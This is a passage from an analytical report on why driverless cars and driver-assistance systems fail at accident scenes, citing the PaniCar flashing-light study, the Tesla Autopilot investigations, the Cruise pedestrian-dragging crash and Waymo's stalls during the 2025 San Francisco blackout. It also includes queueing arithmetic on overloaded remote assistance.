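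Companies with large fleets can search their own logs for footage from the driver's view. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (2022) described an early effort in which researchers recorded about 12,000 different vehicles with a self-driving fleet, labeled each as a police car, ambulance, fire truck or other vehicle, and marked whether each emergency vehicle's lights were flashing. Many of the 12,000 were ordinary vehicles, so that total is not comparable to the 28 ambulances and police vehicles in nuScenes. Most of the emergency vehicles had their lights on, which makes the data more relevant to emergency scenes than pictures of parked patrol cars.

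A search like this can miss scenes because Waymo's rules depend on labels its software has already assigned to objects and their movements. If the software labels a firefighter as a traffic cone, a rule for finding uniformed people will miss the scene. Xu and colleagues partly compensate by also using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for unusual objects.

Developers can also generate scenes for training or tests. *DeepAccident* (2023) contains designed accidents in which two vehicles collide at a junction while two others follow. It has six patterns of crossing paths, each with and without traffic lights, and varies the weather, time of day and surrounding traffic at random. All of its designs are about how a collision happens, so they could help a car predict a primary failure, but scenes with the police, cones and hoses present in the next half hour would have to be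 designed separately. Another approach is to alter real images. For *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency lighting, Feldman, Shams and colleagues built a dataset of more than 40,000 images, partly by adding artificial lights.

Simulated scenes are easy to generate in large numbers, but they vary only in ways that somebody thought to vary. A thousand simulated crashes in different weather won't include an officer waving cars onto the sidewalk unless a designer, or a model trained on similar cases, adds one.

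It is uncertain whether disrupted scenes are rarer in the data than in the world, and the public counts give little support for the idea. The 15 hours of driving behind nuScenes would cover 300 miles at 20 mph. The dataset contains 28 ambulances and police vehicles, or about one every 11 miles, which is more frequent than Live in the Future's estimate of one every 40. The two rates measure different things, because the estimate covers only vehicles responding to a call, but they give no sign of a shortage. If there is one emergency scene per 5,000 miles, 300 miles should contain about 0.06 of them, so it would not be surprising to find none.

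The claim that disrupted scenes are missing from training data is more plausible for storms, floods and blackouts, when whole fleets may stop driving. A company that searches its logs for ordinary crashes can easily end up with a larger share of crash scenes in its training data than its cars meet on the road.

### What rarity does to learning

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of error, averaged over all examples. If q is the share of disrupted examples, then

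average loss = (1 − q) × ordinary loss + q × disrupted loss

Suppose q is 0.03% and the loss on disrupted examples is ten times the loss on ordinary ones. Halving the loss on disrupted examples would lower the average loss by only about 0.15%, and so would a 0.15% improvement on ordinary examples. Because disrupted scenes are so rare, training may do little to correct even large errors in them. For the same reason, a company's overall failure rate hides a high failure ratio.

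Developers can counter this by showing the model rare examples more often. If each disrupted example appears 100 times as often, the share of such examples rises from 0.03% to about 2.9%. But repeating four crash scenes adds no new ones, and the model may memorize those four without learning anything that helps in other scenes.

The number of different examples a model needs depends on what it has to learn. Liu and colleagues started with a detector for common objects and gave it ten examples of each of four rarer kinds, including police vehicles. They added a separate branch to the model for each new kind so that learning it would disturb the others less. The detector learned to find the rare objects and kept its accuracy on the common ones. The researchers left out ambulances because they had only two examples, too few for both training and testing. Ten examples may therefore be enough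 to start recognizing police cars, but these have a fairly standard shape, which emergency scenes lack.

The best-known measurement of the effect of rarity comes from models that match images with text. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in the models' training data. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency:

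accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples then adds the same amount, b, to accuracy. If b were 8 percentage points, a model with 27,701 examples of one object and 26 of another would be about 24 points more accurate on the common one. Going from 2 ambulances to 20 would improve accuracy on ambulances as much as going from 27,701 cars to 277,010 would improve it on cars, and would take only 18 more examples.

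That finding is about naming things in pictures, so it may not carry over to driving. Xu and colleagues later ran a more direct test, scoring driving models from 4 to 10 by how closely their planned paths matched paths that human raters had judged. Training on Waymo's clips of rare and difficult situations raised a model's score in such situations from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more cameras raised it by a similar amount, to 7.30. The rare clips had a small effect, but there were only 2,037 of them across 11 categories, so few can have shown emergency scenes.

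Their results also suggest that knowledge from outside driving can make up for some missing examples. The best model they discuss in detail, which scored 7.986, builds on a general model trained on language and images. Its developers combined Waymo's rare clips with a dataset that Xu and colleagues describe as mostly routine driving. Xu and colleagues suggest that models of this type can use general knowledge to reason their way to an answer. However, the developers also trained this model to maximize the score used for the ranking, so general knowledge may not explain all of its lead.

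A driver who meets two emergency scenes a year has far less practice with them than a robotaxi fleet, but can usually work out what an officer wants. So if an AI system's failure ratio is much higher than the human one, too few examples can't be the only cause. The ratio also depends on how much the model can learn from each example and on what it already knows.

### How many there should be

Whether the share of disrupted scenes is too small depends on what it ought to be. The logarithmic formula gives a rough answer. Suppose accuracy in each kind of situation improves by the same amount for every tenfold increase in examples. Let n be the number of examples of one kind of situation, and let w be what is at stake there, meaning how often the situation occurs multiplied by the cost of a failure in it. The value of one more example is then proportional to

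w / n

If this value is higher for one kind of situation than for another, a developer with a fixed number of examples can gain by replacing some of the second kind with more of the first. The best mix makes w / n equal for every kind of situation, so each kind's share of the examples should match its share of what is at stake.

If disrupted scenes make up 0.1% of driving and a failure there does ten times as much harm as elsewhere, they should make up about 1% of the training examples. If a failure does the same harm everywhere, 0.1% is already the right share.

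Some failures clearly do more harm in disrupted scenes. Live in the Future cites American Heart Association figures of a 7 to 10 percent drop in cardiac arrest survival for each minute that defibrillation is delayed. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for one minute is usually a nuisance, but if it holds up an ambulance for that minute, a patient could die.

In Goodall's Virginia data, nearly 14% of crashes followed an earlier incident, a large share given that probably little driving takes place near such incidents. But many of those crashes happened in queues, and the back of a queue can look like ordinary congestion, which driving datasets contain plenty of. The case for more data is therefore stronger for the unusual parts of a disrupted scene, such as officers, flooded lanes and dark traffic signals, than for the traffic behind it.

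Disrupted scenes are thus probably underrepresented, relative to their share of harm, in any dataset that samples everyday driving without adjustment. This may not be true of the data that robotaxi companies use. Every clip in Waymo's public collection shows a situation that reviewers considered rare or difficult, and the company could give such clips as much weight in training as it likes. Waymo has not published the mix of data it uses to train its own cars.

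Recent events suggest that practice with such scenes has not been enough. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had confirmed in closed-course tests that Waymo's cars could recognize officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Less than two years later, Waymo filed the hand-signal recall that Rivers describes. The other recall was over closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's fix did not work at first. According to Wilkins, Waymo updated its software on November 6, 2026, after at least eight incidents, and within days three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. These closures were planned, but cones also mark lanes closed after a crash.

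The recalls do not show that the training data lacked officers or cones. A car can recognize an officer correctly and still start moving too soon because of how its software weighs a hand signal against a green light. Training on more pictures of officers would not fix that problem.

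## What goes wrong when an automated vehicle reaches an accident scene

Most driving software works in stages. It detects the objects around the vehicle, predicts where they will go, decides which traffic rules apply, and then steers, accelerates or brakes. Each stage does little to check the previous stage's output, so an early error can affect how the vehicle moves.

In the invented junction example, a taxi stopped across the only open lane. Its software might have failed to detect a police car because of the glare from the car's flashing lights. It might have wrongly predicted that the officer would move out of the way, or treated the lane normally used by oncoming traffic as forbidden despite the officer's signal. Or it might have made none of these mistakes and still chosen a bad place to stop. Any of these errors could leave the same lane blocked for an ambulance, but each needs a different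 repair.

### Detection under flashing lights

An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, because otherwise the vehicle would brake for reflections and shadows. With a threshold of 0.5, a parked car that scores 0.3 never reaches the later stages of the software.

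In the PaniCar study, Feldman and colleagues tested how emergency lights affect detectors' confidence scores for a car. They fitted red and blue flashers, bought online, to a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, first with the flashers off and then on. They ran four widely used detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. The scores held steady above 0.9 with the flashers off but fluctuated with them on, dipping below 0.4 for at least three detectors. In one pair of frames, SSD's score for the car was 0.98 with the flashers off and 0.03 with them on.

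The 0.03 is a low point, and scores recovered between flashes. The swings appeared in footage from seven commercial driver-assistance systems (Tesla's, one from an unnamed manufacturer and five cheaper off-the-shelf products) and from a smartphone.

The probable cause is lens flare, light that scatters inside the camera and changes the car's colors in the image. The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate at which a light sensor recorded the flashers. At 60 mph a car travels about 68 feet in one cycle. Failing to detect a parked police car for part of that distance need not be dangerous if the software keeps a record that it was there. Many systems include a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, but Feldman and colleagues tried three common trackers and none made up for the lost detections.

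The flashers' effect on detection depended on which flasher was used and how dark it was. With a blue flasher, Faster R-CNN still scored the car at 0.9 or more in about 90% of frames, while with a red and blue one, 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. To test the effect of darkness, the researchers filmed a Ford Fiesta from five meters away as daylight faded. Scores stayed high in daylight with the flashers on and in the dark with the flashers off, so testing only darkness or only flashers would have revealed little wrong. When it was dark and the flashers were on, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell to 0.59, compared with 0.95 in the brightest light.

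Existing programs for removing flare did not solve the problem. On frames from YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, Faster R-CNN averaged 0.63 without cleaning and at most 0.59 with it. Feldman and colleagues therefore built Caracetamol, which cleans each frame with a network trained on emergency lights, then passes it to a copy of the detector retrained on night images with artificial flashers. The original detector also runs on the uncleaned frame, and the system keeps whatever that detector finds.

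With the cleaning and retraining, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.81 for Faster R-CNN, from 0.50 to 0.71 for an older version of YOLO, and only from 0.49 to 0.56 for SSD. The benefit for YOLO depends on the threshold, because the share of its scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100% while the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. None of the measures counted false alarms, so it is unclear whether the retrained detectors also report more cars that aren't there.

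Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector, so they tested other developers' software with Tesla's camera. Their results show a weakness in common detectors but only suggest an explanation for Tesla's crashes. In response to the findings, NHTSA said it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present."

### The Tesla crashes and the drivers' part in them

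The crashes that prompted the study involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. According to The Verge's *Tesla autopilot crash emergency vehicle probe nhtsa*, most happened after dark at scenes marked by warning lights, flares, cones or a lit arrow board. That fits the PaniCar results, although darkness also makes such scenes harder for the driver.

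By June 2022 the investigators had revised their list to sixteen crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that collision warnings came on just before impact in most of these crashes and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. Many of the cars therefore detected an obstacle, but too late to avoid hitting it.

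The drivers had more time, since in the crashes with video the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 60 mph that is about 700 feet, more than twice the distance an alert driver needs to stop on a dry road. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine had received no alert about their attention before the final minute. Tesla checked whether drivers had their hands on the wheel, and these drivers mostly passed that check without watching the road closely enough to react.

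On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash, which left no time for a useful handover. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, simulated handovers at highway road works using a simple formula for a driver's performance t seconds after taking control:

performance = min(1, A₀ + rt)

Here A₀ is performance at the moment of takeover, r is the rate of recovery, and 1 is normal driving. In an invented example, a driver who starts at 0.6 and gains 0.05 a second takes eight seconds to recover fully. In the simulation, late or inadequate takeovers easily led to new traffic conflicts.

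The investigation later widened to 956 crashes of many kinds. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of these frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it more than they should and did too little to keep them attentive. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) calls the result a "critical safety gap." Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall fixed the problem.

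Both the software and the drivers contributed to these crashes. Autopilot did not deal with the parked vehicle in time. An attentive driver could have, but the system's design made inattention more likely. The investigation cannot establish how often Autopilot fails, because Tesla learns of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment.

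### Prediction when people stop moving normally

After detecting an object, the software has to predict where the object will be in the next few seconds. Those predictions rely on usual patterns of movement, which don't hold at accident scenes. A stopped car may stay there for an hour, and a firefighter watching a hose may step backward into traffic. A person who has just been hit by a car doesn't move like a pedestrian or a vehicle.

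A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, encountered that last case in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. Cruise (2024) published an investigation in a filing to a California regulator, including a technical root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove toward the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman had started to cross against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan, probably because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

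The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route and found none, so it did not use them to anticipate the primary failure.

The first impact then made her hard to track, and within a second the software was classifying her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. After detecting something unidentified in the road ahead, the software sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. The robotaxi had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

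Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, a total of more than three seconds when only 2.9 were available. But braking also delays a car's arrival, so a driver would not have needed to finish braking within 2.9 seconds. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had commanded full braking 0.78 seconds before impact. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and reacted in two seconds would have been braking 0.9 seconds before impact, perhaps just in time. A slower driver, or one who did not see the first collision, would have hit her.

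In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. The robotaxi sped up toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk because its software predicted with high confidence that she would be clear in time. For the moment she landed in front of it, Exponent compared the robotaxi with a person who could not have reacted as fast. Koopman also advises treating the findings as the most favorable account available, because Cruise commissioned the investigation and redacted parts of it.

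### Which rule applies

A car that detects everything at a crash site and correctly predicts how it will all move can still follow the wrong rule. Lane markings and traffic signals are designed for normal conditions, and a signal will turn green even if a firefighter is kneeling in the junction. An officer's gesture, a flare or a row of cones reflects what someone at the scene knows about the present danger, so it has to take priority over the markings and the signal.

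Flares and cones also guide traffic where no officer is standing. A flare may lie well upstream of the wreck to warn drivers before they reach the queue. A line of cones slanting across a lane means the lane is closing, even though the painted lines continue straight ahead. Software that treats each cone only as an object to avoid may steer between two of them into the closed lane.

This kind of mistake is hard for the car's own software to detect. If the car misses an officer's raised hand and drives through a green light, it has followed every rule the software applied. No part has failed and its confidence scores may be normal, so there may be nothing to trigger a fallback or a call to remote assistance.

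A car can't simply obey every wave, because people near roads also wave to friends, hail taxis and try to stop robotaxis for fun. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who gesture near a car is an officer directing it, and the software tells officers from others correctly 97% of the time. It would almost certainly identify the officer, but it would also mistake about 30 other people for officers, so only about 3% of the people it identified as officers would be real ones. Uniforms, flashing lights and nearby cones can improve those odds, but darkness or smoke may hide them.

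An automated vehicle may stop for no reason if it wrongly obeys a bystander, or drive into an emergency scene if it wrongly ignores an officer. Software that strongly favors the traffic signal over a person's directions will make the second error more often, and that error does the most harm at disrupted scenes.

In April 2026, Austin police commander William White said that Waymos often failed to recognize or respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what the company had told first responders (WIRED, *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*). His account is evidence that the problem recurred, but it does not show whether the cars failed to detect the gestures or detected them but prioritized something else.

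### Moving again after a collision

After the Cruise robotaxi hit the woman, its software would either stop the car where it was or pull it over, depending on where on the car the impact had occurred. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but after a side impact, which the software rated as less severe, it would move to the outermost lane and stop there.

The collision system located the impact from its last available track of the woman. At that moment, the lidar sensors that fed the system detected only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it, and recorded a side impact.

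The robotaxi was wrong to try to pull over, but it was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed still. However, its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Either error alone would probably have been harmless. The map error could have gone unnoticed for months of ordinary driving, since it mattered only when the car tried to pull over there.

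The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Her body was holding back one of the wheels, and after about four seconds of movement, a check for mechanical trouble detected the mismatch in wheel speeds and triggered an immediate stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet.

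The collision system already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not by itself have prevented the dragging. The system needed the pedestrian's correct location. The error is best understood as one that passed between stages. The software lost track of her after the first collision, misplaced her in the second, and chose its response based on that position.

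The comparison with human drivers is much clearer for the dragging than for the impact. Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating. So many people might not have avoided the robotaxi's first impact, but the dragging was mostly due to the AI. Real drivers don't always meet Exponent's standard, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

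Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact but could not help because the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it, and that a short wait for remote advice would have been justified. He suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic had encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. San Francisco's fire chief has the opposite complaint about Waymo's cars, telling WIRED that "their default is to freeze." Stopping and moving can each be dangerous, so a rule that always prefers one will fail at some scenes.

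In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software, which ran on 950 vehicles according to NHTSA. Cruise said the defect could cause a car to pull over after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. That description is accurate for this crash but narrow, because a cyclist tangled in the bodywork or a person hidden from the sensors by smoke could also make it unclear whether the car could move safely.

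### A pattern without a rate

Exponent found no broken hardware or software in the Cruise robotaxi. Engineers call it a functional insufficiency when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, used the same term in a July 2026 letter about driverless cars' failures around first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The letter lists cars blocking ambulances, driving into emergency scenes, and failing to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

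Koopman notes that Cruise's chief executive called the 2023 crash an "edge case" when the company decided to keep its fleet on the road. Morrison rejects that label for emergency scenes. The exact sequence of events in the crash was rare, but it is not rare for a person to be lying in the road after a collision. A design team that plans only for sequences it has already imagined will keep encountering new ones.

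The letter is good evidence that the failures recur and that they involve several stages of the driving task. But it gives neither a rate nor a count of incidents, and according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), it names no company or specific incident. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies the main target as Waymo, which was then operating driverless cars in 11 US cities. The "disturbing trend" that Morrison describes could partly reflect fleet growth, because a growing fleet would produce more incidents each month even if its cars performed no worse at any given scene.

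There is no matching figure for human drivers. Morrison mentions that people who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, which implies that some do it, but the letter does not compare how often. For crashes in general, Waymo reports that its cars have 0.28 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, against 1.63 for a human benchmark. These averages don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than people at accident scenes, and they leave out harmful stops altogether. If people crash five times as often in disrupted scenes, a first guess based on the freeway studies, their rate there would be about 8.2 per million miles. Waymo's rate would have to rise 29-fold to match it. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles were disrupted, even that rise would add less than 3% to its overall rate.

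Newer kinds of driving model might avoid some of the errors described here. An end-to-end model plans a path from sensor data without passing a fixed list of objects between stages, so a faint image of a police car need not be discarded for falling below a threshold. A model with general knowledge might also work out that a person who disappears at the moment of impact could be under the car. These are reasonable hopes, but no public study appears to have compared such models with older systems at accident scenes. One such model leads on Waymo's clips of rare situations, but this is only weak evidence because the test scores planned paths, whereas the harm in the Cruise crash came from a series of decisions over several seconds, each of which changed the scene for the next.

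The label "end-to-end" doesn't guarantee that a single model handles the whole task, since Exponent applies it to just the part of Cruise's software that predicted how people and vehicles would move. Using a single model could also make failures harder to explain. Exponent could trace the dragging to a misplaced track and a mislabeled lane because Cruise's software had recorded them separately.

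## When the backup is overloaded by the same event

After the Cruise crash, remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds. In a citywide blackout, a robotaxi may wait far longer for advice because hundreds of other cars need the same staff at the same time. The car can then block a junction even if its software works as well as on any other night.

A small team can advise a large fleet only because each car seldom needs help and different cars need it at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43. The assistants answer requests but do not watch the cars continuously, and a car's software can reject their advice.

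### A queue for advice

The average number of assistants at work at any moment is

busy assistants = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes, so the rates in this example are illustrative. If each of 3,000 cars sends a request every three hours, and each request takes an assistant two minutes, the team receives 1,000 requests an hour and about 33 of the 70 assistants are busy on average. As long as the cars' problems are unrelated, that number will usually stay between about 22 and 45, and waits will be near zero.

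A blackout gives many cars the same problem at once. If each request takes two minutes, 70 assistants can handle 2,100 an hour. If the blackout causes 800 cars to each send one extra request every 34 minutes, they add about 1,400 an hour, raising demand from 1,000 to 2,400. The backlog then grows by 300 requests an hour. Because the team clears 35 requests a minute, a request made after one hour waits nearly nine minutes, and one made after two hours waits about 17.

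Waiting times give little warning of an overload because they stay short until the team is nearly at capacity. At 1,900 requests an hour, the team is working at 90% of capacity, but in a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait is only about five seconds.

The disruption can also reduce capacity. An assistant probably needs longer to judge a dark junction full of pedestrians than an ordinary double-parked van. If the average request takes three minutes, the same 70 people can handle only 1,400 requests an hour. If 2,400 arrive each hour, a request made at the end of the first hour waits about 43 minutes.

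Slow answers can also generate more requests, because a car that waits in a junction blocks the cars behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from San Francisco. Suppose that once a backlog exists, every five requests trigger one more, and those trigger others at the same rate. The formula for crash chains also applies here, so 1,900 original requests an hour become 1,900/(1 − 0.2), or 2,375. The team could easily have handled 1,900 if it had started the hour with no backlog, but because it started with one, it falls further behind.

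An overloaded backup can greatly increase the failure ratio. If a car needs help at 1% of junctions and help comes too late 1% of the time, the car stalls at 1 junction in 10,000, assuming the two are unrelated. In a blackout, it might need help at 20% of junctions and get it too late half the time, so it would stall at 1 junction in 10. The failure ratio is then 1,000, even though the car needs help only 20 times as often. Human drivers don't have this problem because they don't need anyone's permission to cross.

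### The San Francisco blackout

The best documented example is the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

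Waymo had detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. Firefighters set out for the substation at 2:18 p.m., and when the first crew arrived two minutes later, a Waymo car was blocking traffic there. The crew had to stop and move it so that other crews could get in. This account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

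At about 3 p.m. Waymo's own facilities lost power, and the company began to call some cars back to the depot. The cars' software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports no notable trouble with these requests until about 5 p.m., when their volume rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions until an answer came.

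At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance left for an address south of Market Street, but a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a recovery team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo was fully blocking a Chinatown street that a fire crew needed to reach a burning building. A dispatcher reported being on hold about that car at 5:45 and was still on hold at 5:53.

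Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but by SFMTA's count, reports of problem vehicles were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m. The mayor sent Waymo's chief executive five text messages in three hours, listing places where cars were blocking traffic, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

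Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, probably mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for a dispatcher on a day when the city's emergency line received roughly 40% more calls than usual.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. These stops averaged nearly two per vehicle and totaled at least 53 vehicle-hours. In more than 96% of them, the car ended up driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

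Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion and other people's erratic driving, and that it can't always tell whether help was necessary. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* also reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been about one for every four or five crossings. The true rate was lower, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

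SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The sevenfold increase is a rough measure of the blackout's effect, because it counts reports and the agency believes its staff were too busy to record many incidents. There is no matching count for human drivers, who were also stuck in the gridlock. One resident told Fortune that his Uber driver had to swerve through a group of five Waymos at a junction, so at least some human drivers could still get across.

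### Why the answers came late

Waymo blames the volume of confirmation requests. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The timing supports this explanation, since cars with the same software crossed dark signals without notable trouble for several hours, then stalled when requests surged. But the sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, so the junctions became harder to read at about the same time, which may partly explain the surge.

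A backlog is a poor explanation for the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the surge. The hotline had also had problems before. SFMTA describes an afternoon in June 2025 when dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

Failures in the mobile network may have added to the delays. Axios reports that the power cut knocked out cellular service as well as traffic signals. According to LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson said two days after the blackout that its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Waymo later mentioned only the volume of requests in its account to the regulator. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves, so a total and lasting loss of contact seems unlikely, but a patchy network could have slowed many answers.

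Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested another possible cause before Waymo published its explanation. He has seen companies with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff are overloaded, and he thinks this can cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. In the queue example, a car blocking an ambulance would wait nine minutes if assistants took requests strictly in order, but only seconds if the same number of assistants took the most urgent first. Smith also suggested that assistants may have answered but the cars' software rejected their advice.

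Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former NHTSA adviser, argues that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures and that the federal government should require them.

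Waymo's explanation largely supports the critics. A company that knows how many cars it has and how often they request help can estimate how many assistants a large blackout would require. But the software and operations problems can't be fully separated, because a cautious rule in the software produced the requests. That rule was sensible for a few dozen cars but became a hazard when it was left unchanged for several hundred.

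Outsiders can't check the calculation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that at a conference with the regulator in January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline, calling them trade secrets. Waymo released both three weeks later. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March, Waymo would not disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, or when it would have more capacity. The worldwide figures of 70 assistants and 3,000 cars give an approximate ratio, but they date from two months after the blackout.

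The rest of the industry is no more open about how often remote assistants intervene, which is the number that matters most. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies all refused to disclose it. The investigation also looks closely at latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad. That difference could matter when a scene is changing quickly, but it is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes for an assistant to become free.

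### Other supports that fail together

Remote assistants need the car to have power, a network connection and a usable map, and they need a crew that can reach it when advice is not enough. One event can disrupt several of these at once. In San Francisco, the power cut knocked out traffic signals, disrupted mobile service, affected Waymo's facilities and congested the streets that tow trucks needed.

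Many robotaxis plan their routes on a stored map, so someone has to tell the fleet when a road closes. On the night of the blackout, the city messaged automated-vehicle companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to tell them to avoid the area around the Chinatown fire, but a Waymo still blocked the fire crew. It is unclear from the city's account whether the message reached the car late or the car was already there and unable to leave. These two problems need different fixes.

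Batteries became the problem on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. The gridlock and unplanned road closures that followed, rather than the planned crowd itself, made the area a disrupted one. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show. According to the mayor's letter, robotaxis were struggling with the traffic before the fireworks began, and by the end they were blocking key streets and trapping public shuttles.

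Waymo told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that the congestion had caused some cars to run out of battery while idling. An electric car uses little energy standing still, but a robotaxi has to keep its computers and sensors running. If these and the heating together draw 4 kilowatts from an 80 kilowatt-hour battery, they use 5% of a full charge every hour. A car due to reach a charger with 10% left would then be flat after two hours in a jam.

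A flat battery also changes the kind of help a car needs. Advice can't move the car, so a truck has to get through the same jam to reach it. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo employees and local authorities took several hours to reach and clear the vehicles.

Cars that need a recovery crew wait in a second queue, which has far less capacity than the first. In the blackout, about one stop in 25 required a person to retrieve the car. If Waymo had ten crews and each retrieval took 45 minutes, 63 retrievals would take nearly five hours, and more than nine if traffic doubled the time for each. (The number of crews and the 45 minutes are invented.) Police officers and firefighters end up doing some of this work. City officials said at the March hearing that it was not the responders' job, and Waymo's representatives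 agreed that the responders were doing too much of it.

### A stoppage that began inside the fleet

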